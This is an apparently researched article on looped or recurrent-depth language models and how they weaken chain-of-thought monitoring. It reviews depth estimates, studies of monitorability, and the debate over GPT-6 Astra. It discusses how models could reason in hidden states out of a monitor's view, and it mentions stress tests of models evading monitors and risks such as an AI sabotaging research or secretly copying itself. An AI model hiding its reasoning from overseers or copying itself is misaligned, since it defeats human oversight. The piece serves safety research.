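2. Developers have not added new kinds of output without that origin, such as invented tokens or raw internal states.
3. Developers have not modified the model to treat the outputs as a code for some other kind of data.

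A developer can apply this rule before training, knowing only the design and the training plan. But the rule can count text as readable when nobody can read it. If a model's chain of thought gradually turns into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning, its measured depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number developers can use when deciding which models to build, and they recommend measuring the text's legibility separately.

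They also count operations differently, treating any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step, so a circuit can often merge several multiplications and additions. By this count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954 instead of 4,490. A depth figure therefore means little in a comparison unless the other models' depths are counted the same way.

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, an internal state of $d$ numbers per token and a text of $S$ tokens, their approximate formula is

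$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. As a rough illustration for Huginn, suppose $d$ is 5,000 and $S$ is 4,096. Each layer then contributes $4 \times 13 + 12 + 17 = 81$ steps.

| Iterations | Layers in sequence | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 650 |
| 32 | 132 | 10,700 |
| 64 | 260 | 21,100 |

Sheffield and colleagues found no value above 17,000 among open models with a readable chain of thought. By this estimate, a model with 3.5 billion parameters would exceed that figure just by running for 64 iterations.

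Ordinary scaling increases depth much more slowly than recurrence does. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that continues and training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will double every three to four years. A developer who runs the whole stack of layers twice doubles the depth immediately.

Depth can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, has an unusually high depth score because each layer makes two runs of a long routine that rescales 16 numbers. The routine has no learned parameters, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

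### A deep model that stays fairly transparent

DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, shows how much the choice of readable points can matter. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Like a looped model, it applies the same network to its own results. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens, which people can read, along with vectors that they can't.

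*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares DiffusionGemma with the ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size. The paper uses the automatic calculator from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which gives bounds for Gemma 3 about 28% higher than those worked out by hand.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
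| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The middle row assumes all 48 revisions. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make its depth about a third as large.

To find out which row is more accurate, the researchers restricted the vectors to information about tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%. Performance on coding, math and science tests stayed the same. Most of these tokens were guesses at the final text, for the same position or one nearby. Even at the first revision, more than 85% were recognizable as such guesses or as words close in meaning to the final text. The model apparently used its vectors mostly to draft its answer.

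Some reasoning still disappeared from the final text. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 appeared in the intermediate drafts but not in the finished answer.

Engels and colleagues found that monitoring worked about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma writes long answers in successive blocks, so much of its reasoning still passes through finished text. They warn that the result depends on the model's design, which keeps the vectors close to language by building each one as a weighted mixture of the vectors for actual tokens. A model without this step, or one with much more reinforcement learning, might use its vectors in ways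 that are harder to read.

Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as deep because its vectors didn't start out as human-readable material. They think this kind of interpretability research is worthwhile but doubt it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, especially in larger models. The two papers therefore disagree less about DiffusionGemma than about whether developers should rely on being able to translate a model's internal states after building it.

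### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model had a new "looping reasoning architecture" (*OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*). According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the outlet compared the technique to Huginn's and said that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

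OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Axios, in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), reports that OpenAI disputes the claim that a new technique may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor the chain of thought a core research goal.

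OpenAI may not have confirmed that Astra loops at all. Pachocki and his colleagues claimed that they had limited the looping, which implies that there is some, and Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. But Pachocki didn't mention looping in his statement about depth. Raschka treats the architecture as unconfirmed and notes that the statement would also fit a model with more ordinary layers, but he thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping because the technique has worked well in published research.

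Other estimates are more speculative. The forum post gives a guess of three or four iterations for Astra, assuming that one pass through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or a little shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. These estimates don't give an actual depth, because outsiders don't know how deep GPT-4 is.

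### Does it matter how a model gets its depth?

One argument in the forum post, credited to a commentator called thebes, is that only total depth matters. A model that runs 32 layers twice can't do a longer chain of hidden steps than one that runs 64 different layers once. The post suggests that the looped model may even be slightly easier to monitor, because both passes must use the same weights. By this argument, people who weren't worried about ordinary models becoming deeper have no special reason to worry about looping.

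The argument seems right for two finished models that always run at the same depth, but a looped model's depth is partly adjustable. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the paper by Sheffield and colleagues, said Pachocki's statement was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at much greater depth, perhaps after a little further training, and whether that would improve its performance. He also asked whether the design made it natural to train much deeper models in future. He said the change would be much less concerning if extra iterations brought little benefit.

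Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, had a similar concern. According to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI's Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, he didn't know whether Astra was significantly harder to monitor than earlier models, but said OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence if it took the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for a common industry standard.

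An ordinary model's depth can't be adjusted this way, and training one with more layers is slower and more expensive. The forum post's author therefore expects that very deep looped models are more likely to be built than equally deep ordinary ones, but agrees that two models with the same maximum depth are equally concerning.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, doubts that limiting depth offers much protection. In comments quoted in the forum post, he says he has asked experts in circuit complexity about this argument, and they have so far agreed that the limit helps only if it is very low. He calls a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". Even a modest depth can allow a great deal of computation. For example, a circuit with a depth of only 20 can add up a million numbers.

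Proposed limits differ widely. Fabien Roger, whom the post also cites, would still say a model relies mainly on text if its hidden paths contained up to 100,000 consecutive operations. He estimates that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so GPT-3 could loop 250 times within his limit. Irving's "hundreds" probably refers to layers rather than operations, but 250 passes through GPT-3's many layers would still far exceed his limit.

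Some evidence suggests that even a difference "within a factor of two" could matter. The forum post cites a study of the longest tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning, where a task's length is the time it takes people. In that study, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with doing tasks twice as long. If that relation held exactly, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post's author, who worked on the study, isn't very confident in the figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

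### How many iterations do large models use?

If extra iterations were very useful, we might expect developers to be using many of them already. Most of the larger looped models that researchers have described use only a few:

- Nanbeige 4.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, runs its 22 layers twice. Raschka reports that its developers tried more passes, but the small gains weren't worth the extra computation and less stable training.
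- The larger Ouro model uses four iterations, but this gives 192 layers in sequence, more than Huginn has with 32 iterations, so a low iteration count doesn't necessarily mean a shallow model.
- A September 2026 study called SMELT ran the middle half of each model's layers twice, in models with up to 54 billion parameters. Raschka reports an estimated saving of 7% to 18% in training computation for the same quality.

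The forum post gives a similar account and lists Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model, as using two iterations. An AI model wrote the post's literature summary, and the post's author had not read most of the papers, so the summary is weaker evidence than the technical descriptions of the other models.

These developers mostly want a better model for the same amount of computation or memory, and two passes may be enough for that. They aren't trying to solve problems harder than those in training by adding iterations, so we can't infer much from their choices about how many iterations that would take. A developer who wanted to solve harder problems this way might accept using much more computation or memory.

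### The hardest problems need the most hidden steps

The supervision proposal relies on running a model for more recurrent steps, which is also what worries Greenblatt, and it works only if the extra steps improve the answers. In existing language models, such as Ouro and the converted TinyLlama, they mostly don't. This is bad for the proposal but somewhat reassuring for monitoring, because a developer gains little by adding steps that make the model worse. If researchers find a way to make extra steps improve the answers, that reassurance will disappear.

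The increase in depth could be large. Bansal and colleagues trained a maze network with 30 iterations, and the biggest maze they show took 20,000. If a model like Huginn needed ten times its average training depth for a hard research question, or 320 iterations, it would run through 1,284 layers before each token. By the rough estimate above, its opaque depth would be about 104,000, six times that of the deepest open chain-of-thought model. Writing ten times as much text would add very little opaque depth to an ordinary model. For Gemma 3 1B, the bound would rise by about 27 steps.

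The increase in unreadable reasoning would also be largest on hard problems, where the model would run for many more iterations. People can't check the answers to these problems, so this is where they would most like to read the reasoning. On easy problems, the model would run for few iterations, and people could check its answers anyway.

A developer could limit the number of iterations, but that would also limit how hard a problem the model could solve by iterating. The model could instead run a few iterations, write down an intermediate result, and continue from the text. That keeps the stretches of unreadable reasoning short, but most of the extra steps then come from an ordinary chain of thought, so recurrence adds much less.

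The DiffusionGemma result suggests a third option, making the states between iterations readable. A developer would have to restrict what passes between iterations to something people can read, as Engels and colleagues did, and then check that the model still solved hard problems. Decoding each state into words isn't enough, because the model can still pass on information that the words leave out. The maze networks' output heads, for instance, can show a partial path after every iteration, but the next iteration receives the whole internal state. The restriction worked for DiffusionGemma, whose intermediate states were mostly drafts of the final text. It may be much harder when the state holds a half-finished calculation that the model has never had to put into words.

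## What does a supervisor lose without readable reasoning, and can it be recovered?

When a model writes out its reasoning, a supervisor can correct individual steps during training and read the steps when the model answers new problems. The supervisor can do neither when the model reasons in hidden states. In the hallway problem, for example, the supervisor would see only the answer "36 meters" and not the line where the model ignored the units.

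Correcting steps matters because a correct answer is weak evidence that the method was correct. Some of the models that Kohli and colleagues trained on chains of facts ignored most of the chain and still answered correctly. Labels for the intermediate entities would probably have ruled out that shortcut. But step labels can't exclude every wrong rule. The stop-at-32 rule takes the same steps as the carry rule on every 32-bit string, so labeling each step on those strings would not distinguish the two rules.

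### When a model has to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why written reasoning can be worth reading. It distinguishes between a model that needs to write its reasoning down and one that merely tends to.

The argument from need is that when an ordinary transformer works on a sufficiently hard task, some of its reasoning should appear in text that people can understand. The model has to pass any long enough chain of dependent steps through its text, which serves as its working memory. Language models also learn from human writing, and by default they use words much as people do. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most dangerous things a model could do, such as sabotaging research or secretly copying itself to another computer, probably require enough planning that the model would need to use this working memory.

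The argument from habit is weaker. Models often write out reasoning they could have done silently, and monitors have caught misbehavior by reading it. But a developer could easily weaken the habit, for example by rewarding shorter reasoning.

Recurrent depth weakens the need. Suppose a task takes $n$ consecutive steps and a model can do $k$ of them before it writes a token. The model then has to write down at least

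$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{k} \right\rceil - 1$$

intermediate results. For a task of 600 steps, a model that can do 100 steps at a time needs five. If extra iterations let it do 300 at a time, it needs one, and at 600 it needs none.

The supervision proposal makes this worse because it gives harder problems more iterations. If a 6,000-step problem gets ten times as many iterations, the model still needs to write down only five results, with 1,000 hidden steps in each stretch. An ordinary transformer has to put more of its reasoning into text as problems get harder, but a looped model that works as its designers hope does not have to.

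One reply is that written reasoning was never a full record, and Korbak and colleagues agree. A model can do part of its reasoning in its activations and write only the harmless part, and heavy reinforcement learning might make the text drift from ordinary language. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning, so a monitor could miss them even if the text were accurate. They therefore recommend monitoring as one safety measure among several.

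Because written reasoning is already incomplete, a supervisor loses less without it, but still loses something. A supervisor can argue that an ordinary transformer must leave some trace of a very long calculation in its text. That argument fails when a model can run enough hidden iterations, and the supervisor then has to rely on the model's habit of writing its reasoning down.

Correcting the text can also make it less useful to read. Training that rewards only the final answer puts little pressure on the model's reasoning to look good. If training also rewards particular steps, the model may learn to write steps that the supervisor rates highly but that no longer reflect how it reaches its decisions. Korbak and colleagues still think supervising steps could be worthwhile when results are hard to judge, and they call for more research on the trade-off.

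### Monitoring Ouro at different depths

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether extra iterations make written reasoning less informative. They ran both Ouro Thinking models with four, six and eight iterations on eight sets of questions. In five sets, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and in the other three it included a condition the model should take into account. Another language model read the reasoning and judged whether it showed that the model had used the supplied answer or condition.

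Their score allows for questions that the model could have answered without the cue. Let $a_0$ be the model's success rate without the cue and $a_1$ its success rate with it. At least a share $(a_1 - a_0)/a_1$ of the successes with the cue must be due to the cue. If the monitor flags a share $q$ of those successes, the score is

$$\min\left(\frac{q}{(a_1 - a_0)/a_1},\ 1\right)$$

For example, if the cue raises success from 40% to 80%, at least half of the successes depend on it. A monitor that flags 30% of all successes therefore scores 60%. The score depends only on how many successes the monitor flags, so a monitor could score 100% even if some of the successes it flags didn't depend on the cue.

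The next table gives scores in percent for a monitor that read only the chain of thought, when the model was not told to hide anything.

| Questions | 1.4B, 4 iterations | 1.4B, 8 | 2.6B, 4 | 2.6B, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 36.1 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 61.9 |
| Safety | 38.0 | 30.7 | 28.5 | 38.5 |
| Engineering | 70.5 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Logic | 75.3 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 71.0 |
| Science | 49.5 | 32.8 | 66.2 | 50.0 |
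| Average of all eight sets | 71.0 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 71.9 |

The three sets with an added condition scored between 98% and 100% throughout, so the averages are higher than most rows. Overall, monitoring hardly got worse. In both models, scores fell by about 16 points on the science questions but rose on the health questions. In stress tests of whether the models could avoid the monitor, extra iterations made monitoring worse on some tasks.

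The final responses contained much less information for the monitor than the reasoning did. When the monitor saw only the final response, its average score for the smaller model fell from 33% at four iterations to 17% at eight, while its score for the larger model stayed at about 36%. So the monitor depended even more on the written reasoning when the smaller model ran for more iterations.

Wang and colleagues also compared the looped model Nanbeige 4.2 with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Nanbeige averaged 81%, and the ordinary models scored between 66% and 77%. This is evidence against the idea that any looped model must be hard to monitor, though it doesn't show that looping helps, because the models had different training. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than its earlier models, but given this result, greater capability could explain the decline as well as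 looping could.

These experiments don't test what happens when hidden computation replaces written reasoning. On the questions without cues, the larger Ouro model wrote about 3,700 tokens per answer at four iterations and 3,800 at eight, and its success rate rose only from 35% to 37%. The extra iterations gave it little new ability, so it had no more chance to skip writing out steps. A model that could solve much harder problems by iterating might behave differently. Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn and colleagues that, according to its title, found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable in one setting.

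The test also checks only whether the reasoning reveals the use of a cue. A looped model could mention the user's guess and still do the rest of its calculation without writing it out. A supervisor looking for a mistake in that calculation needs the text to show much more of it.

### Monitoring a model that writes no reasoning

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) studied models that don't write out their intermediate reasoning. The researchers compared versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. One wrote short reasoning steps, while two others, CODI and SIM-CoT, replaced those steps with a few hidden states, much as Coconut does. The researchers say they did not test recurrent depth.

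The models answered grade-school math problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Some prompts contained a hint that gave the correct answer. Some models ignored such hints without training, so the researchers first trained all the models to use them. A response counted as relying on the hint if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitors had to tell whether a response relied on the hint from the hinted run alone.

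Monitors were measured by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random response that relied on the hint higher than one that did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The "familiar" columns below use the same kind of questions the monitors were trained on, and the "new" columns use a different dataset. The familiar values are the new values plus the reported drops in AUROC. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, here the ones at the answer.

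| Model and what the monitor reads | Math, familiar | Math, new | Everyday questions, familiar | Everyday questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI, hidden states decoded into text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
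| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

In math, a text monitor did about 0.11 worse without the written steps, and a probe recovered nearly all of that loss. On everyday questions, the written reasoning gave the monitor no advantage. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the kind of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written.

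They also found out why the text helped in math. When a model copied the hinted answer, the last number in its written calculation contradicted that answer in 79% of cases, compared with 4% when it had not copied the hint. On everyday questions, the model could write plausible support for whatever answer it gave. Its reasoning never mentioned the chosen option in 26% of the hint-following cases and 7% of the others. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-following cases with reasoning from unrelated questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82 because the mismatch was easy to see.

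The everyday questions are probably the better guide to hard problems without clear answers, such as judging a research plan. A model can defend several conclusions about a plan, so its written reasoning may fit its answer even when something else produced that answer.

The probe results are encouraging, but probes depend on examples with known labels. Here the researchers could get the labels by running each question with and without the hint. A supervisor has no such procedure for checking whether a hidden calculation contains an error. A probe trained on easy problems would have to generalize to hard ones, just as a learned evaluator would. In the last column, a change of dataset alone lowered the score of CODI's probe from 0.91 to 0.74 and that of SIM-CoT's almost to chance.

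### Decoding the hidden states

A supervisor might want to turn the hidden states back into words. The standard tool, the logit lens, applies a model's final output step to an intermediate state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If the top token for a model computing (2 + 3) × 4 were "5" halfway through and "20" at the end, this would suggest the model did the addition first.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applies two such tools to Huginn to look for signs of a hidden chain of thought. One, the logit lens, applies only the model's final decoding step to a state. The other, the coda lens, first passes the state through Huginn's two output layers. The choice matters because the repeated block was trained to produce states for those layers. Each of the four repeated layers produces a new state at every iteration, so 32 iterations give 128 states to decode for a single token.

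Neither tool can show that something is absent from a state. The state might hold the number 5 in a form that later layers can use but that doesn't make the token "5" likely. It may also hold several things at once, while the list of top tokens shows only those closest to being output.

In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, the decoded states for math problems were noisy but often contained numbers from the right calculation, while those for everyday questions were mostly unreadable fragments. Training a decoder alongside the model doesn't guarantee readable states. SIM-CoT's own decoder learns during training to reconstruct each written step from the matching hidden state, but on everyday questions it produced the same empty pattern, beginning with the word "People", for every state.

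Decoding worked much better in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026). Shapiro converted a language model with half a billion parameters into a looped one by repeating its middle 12 layers. The model then learned to follow rules such as "Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve, Eve passes to Kai". When the model is asked who has the token after three passes from Ben, its state should represent Max after one iteration, Eve after two and Kai after three.

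During most of training, each iteration had to produce the right intermediate name. In the last 1,000 training steps, Shapiro graded only the final answers, to see whether the model would keep working this way. On new problems of up to four passes, 625 of 640 states still decoded to the correct name.

Shapiro then ran problems for more iterations than they needed. Of the 384 extra states, 357 held the next name in the chain and only one repeated the answer. This is good evidence that each iteration applies the rule once, because a model that had only learned to produce the answer would have stopped at it or given something unrelated.

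It also means that the model never settles, so someone has to decide when to stop it. Shapiro trained a component to choose the number of iterations, and it chose correctly on only 70 of 768 problems, although each problem included the number of passes. With the right number supplied, the model solved 759 of the 768.

Decoding the correct name from the state doesn't prove that the next iteration uses that name, because it could rely on other information in the state. A supervisor could test this by replacing the state for Max with the state for Eve, after which the next iteration should give Kai. This kind of test exposed the shortcut in the fact-chain models. Shapiro says similar "counterfactual splice" measurements show a single computation carried forward, but gives no method or numbers for them. The extra-iteration test is therefore the strongest reported evidence on this point.

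### Labels for each iteration

Training made Shapiro's states readable. This suggests grading every iteration on easy problems, where people often know the intermediate steps as well as the answers. Doing so could restore some of the supervisor's ability to correct steps, and make the states easier to read on hard problems too.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* seems to show that this is a mistake. Its graph task asks whether a path leads from one point to another. At each iteration, information can travel along only one link, so a path of ten links needs ten iterations. The network trained on paths of up to five links with five to eight iterations. The training loss was

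$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\,\ell^{(T)} + \frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell^{(t)}$$

where $\ell^{(t)}$ is the loss of the answer after iteration $t$ and $T$ is the last iteration. With $\alpha = 0$, only the final answer counts. With $\alpha = 1$, every iteration counts equally. The next table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs.

| Grading | Average over all iterations in training | Paths of 10 links, enough iterations | Paths of 12 links, one iteration |
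|---|---|---|---|
| Final iteration only ($\alpha = 0$) | 87.6 | 84 | 50.0 |
| A little weight on every iteration ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 94.1 | 50 | 69.4 |
| Every iteration equally ($\alpha = 1$) | 96.9 | 51 | 65.4 |

When only the final iteration was graded, the network extrapolated by iterating, and solved most paths twice as long as any in training. When earlier iterations were given even a little weight, it did no better than guessing on those paths. A supervisor would not have noticed this from the training results, because the networks that failed on long paths had the better results in training.

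The last column suggests the cause. After one iteration, no information can have crossed 12 links, so a network that answers by tracing paths can only guess and should be right half the time. The step-graded networks did better, so they must have used another clue, such as the number of links in the graph. Using such clues reduces the loss at early iterations but doesn't help the network find paths. Greater width helped the network with final grading solve longer paths, but it only helped the step-graded networks fit their early answers more closely.

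Shapiro also graded each iteration, but against a different label. In the graph task, every iteration had to give the final answer, even those too early to have worked it out. In the passing task, the first iteration had to give Max, the second Eve and the third Kai, each one pass away from what the model already had. A teacher who demands the final answer after one line of working, rather than the result of that line, encourages guessing.

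Ouro's gated training loss also scores every iteration on the same next token. This may be partly why extra iterations don't help Ouro, but the graph task is too different from language to settle that.

The two studies differ in other ways. The graph network was a tiny model trained from scratch to answer yes or no, while Shapiro started from a pretrained model that had to choose among many names. Shapiro also stopped grading the intermediate steps before testing whether they persisted. Neither study tried both kinds of label on the same task, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

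Shapiro measured how far the skill extended by finding where accuracy fell below about 71%, the fourth root of one quarter. If each pass is a choice among four options, a chain of four passes below this accuracy succeeds less often than a single guess.

| Longest chain in training | Length at which accuracy falls below 71% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.75 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 9.01 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 11.61 | 1.45 |
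| 12 | 17.93 | 1.49 |

In a single training run, the model trained on chains of up to 12 passes was right 98% of the time on chains of 12, 86% on chains of 16 and 11% on chains of 22. A supervisor who could label chains of 12 passes would therefore gain about six more passes, and would need to label longer chains to go further.

Models without step labels have gone at least as far. The fact-chain model trained on up to 12 hops and reached 19 with labels only for final answers, and the graph network handled problems twice as long as those it trained on. The tasks and standards for success differ, so we can't rank the methods by these figures. But they suggest that the main benefit of Shapiro's step labels was a state that people could read, rather than the ability to solve longer problems.

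The readable alternative did worse in this experiment. Shapiro trained the same base model to write out every pass as text. After both versions had trained on chains of up to eight passes, the writing model solved nearly all problems with up to ten passes, 10% of those with 11, and none of those with 12 to 14. The looped model solved 53% of the problems with 11 to 14 passes. The looped model had a longer and different training history, so recurrence may not explain the whole difference. Still, such results would give a developer a reason to give up readable reasoning.

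Step labels also require someone to know the steps. People can list the passes from Ben to Kai, but they often can't say how they recognize a good chess move. Step labels commit the network to the procedure people chose. If hard problems need a different procedure, grading the chosen one more carefully won't produce it. The maze and parity networks showed partial answers without step labels, and could learn faster methods of their own.

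### Using the loop to produce text

RELAY, a 2025 method, combines step labels with written reasoning by training each iteration of a looped model to produce the corresponding step of a written solution. The model can then run for more iterations on a longer problem and produce a written solution longer than any in training. These solutions can be used to train an ordinary language model, which writes its reasoning one token at a time.

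The looped model's text is more like a translation of the computation than a record of it. As in the maze networks, each iteration receives the previous one's internal state, not its decoded output, so changing a number in the third written step would not change the fourth. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reads its earlier steps before writing the next one, so such a change can affect everything that follows.

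The ordinary model trained on these solutions uses its own text as working memory, so a supervisor regains the benefits that Korbak and colleagues describe, along with the limits. But this only moves the easy-to-hard problem to an earlier stage. The long solutions come from a looped model working on problems harder than those it has labels for, and if it makes a systematic mistake on them, the ordinary model will learn to write the same mistake.

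This matters less for problems like long addition, where a simple program can check every written step. The text then works like a formal proof and doesn't have to describe how the model found the answer. But in a written argument that a research plan is safe, the individual steps may be as hard to judge as the conclusion. A supervisor would want to know whether the stated reasons led the model to its answer, and a translation of the model's internal state can't guarantee that.
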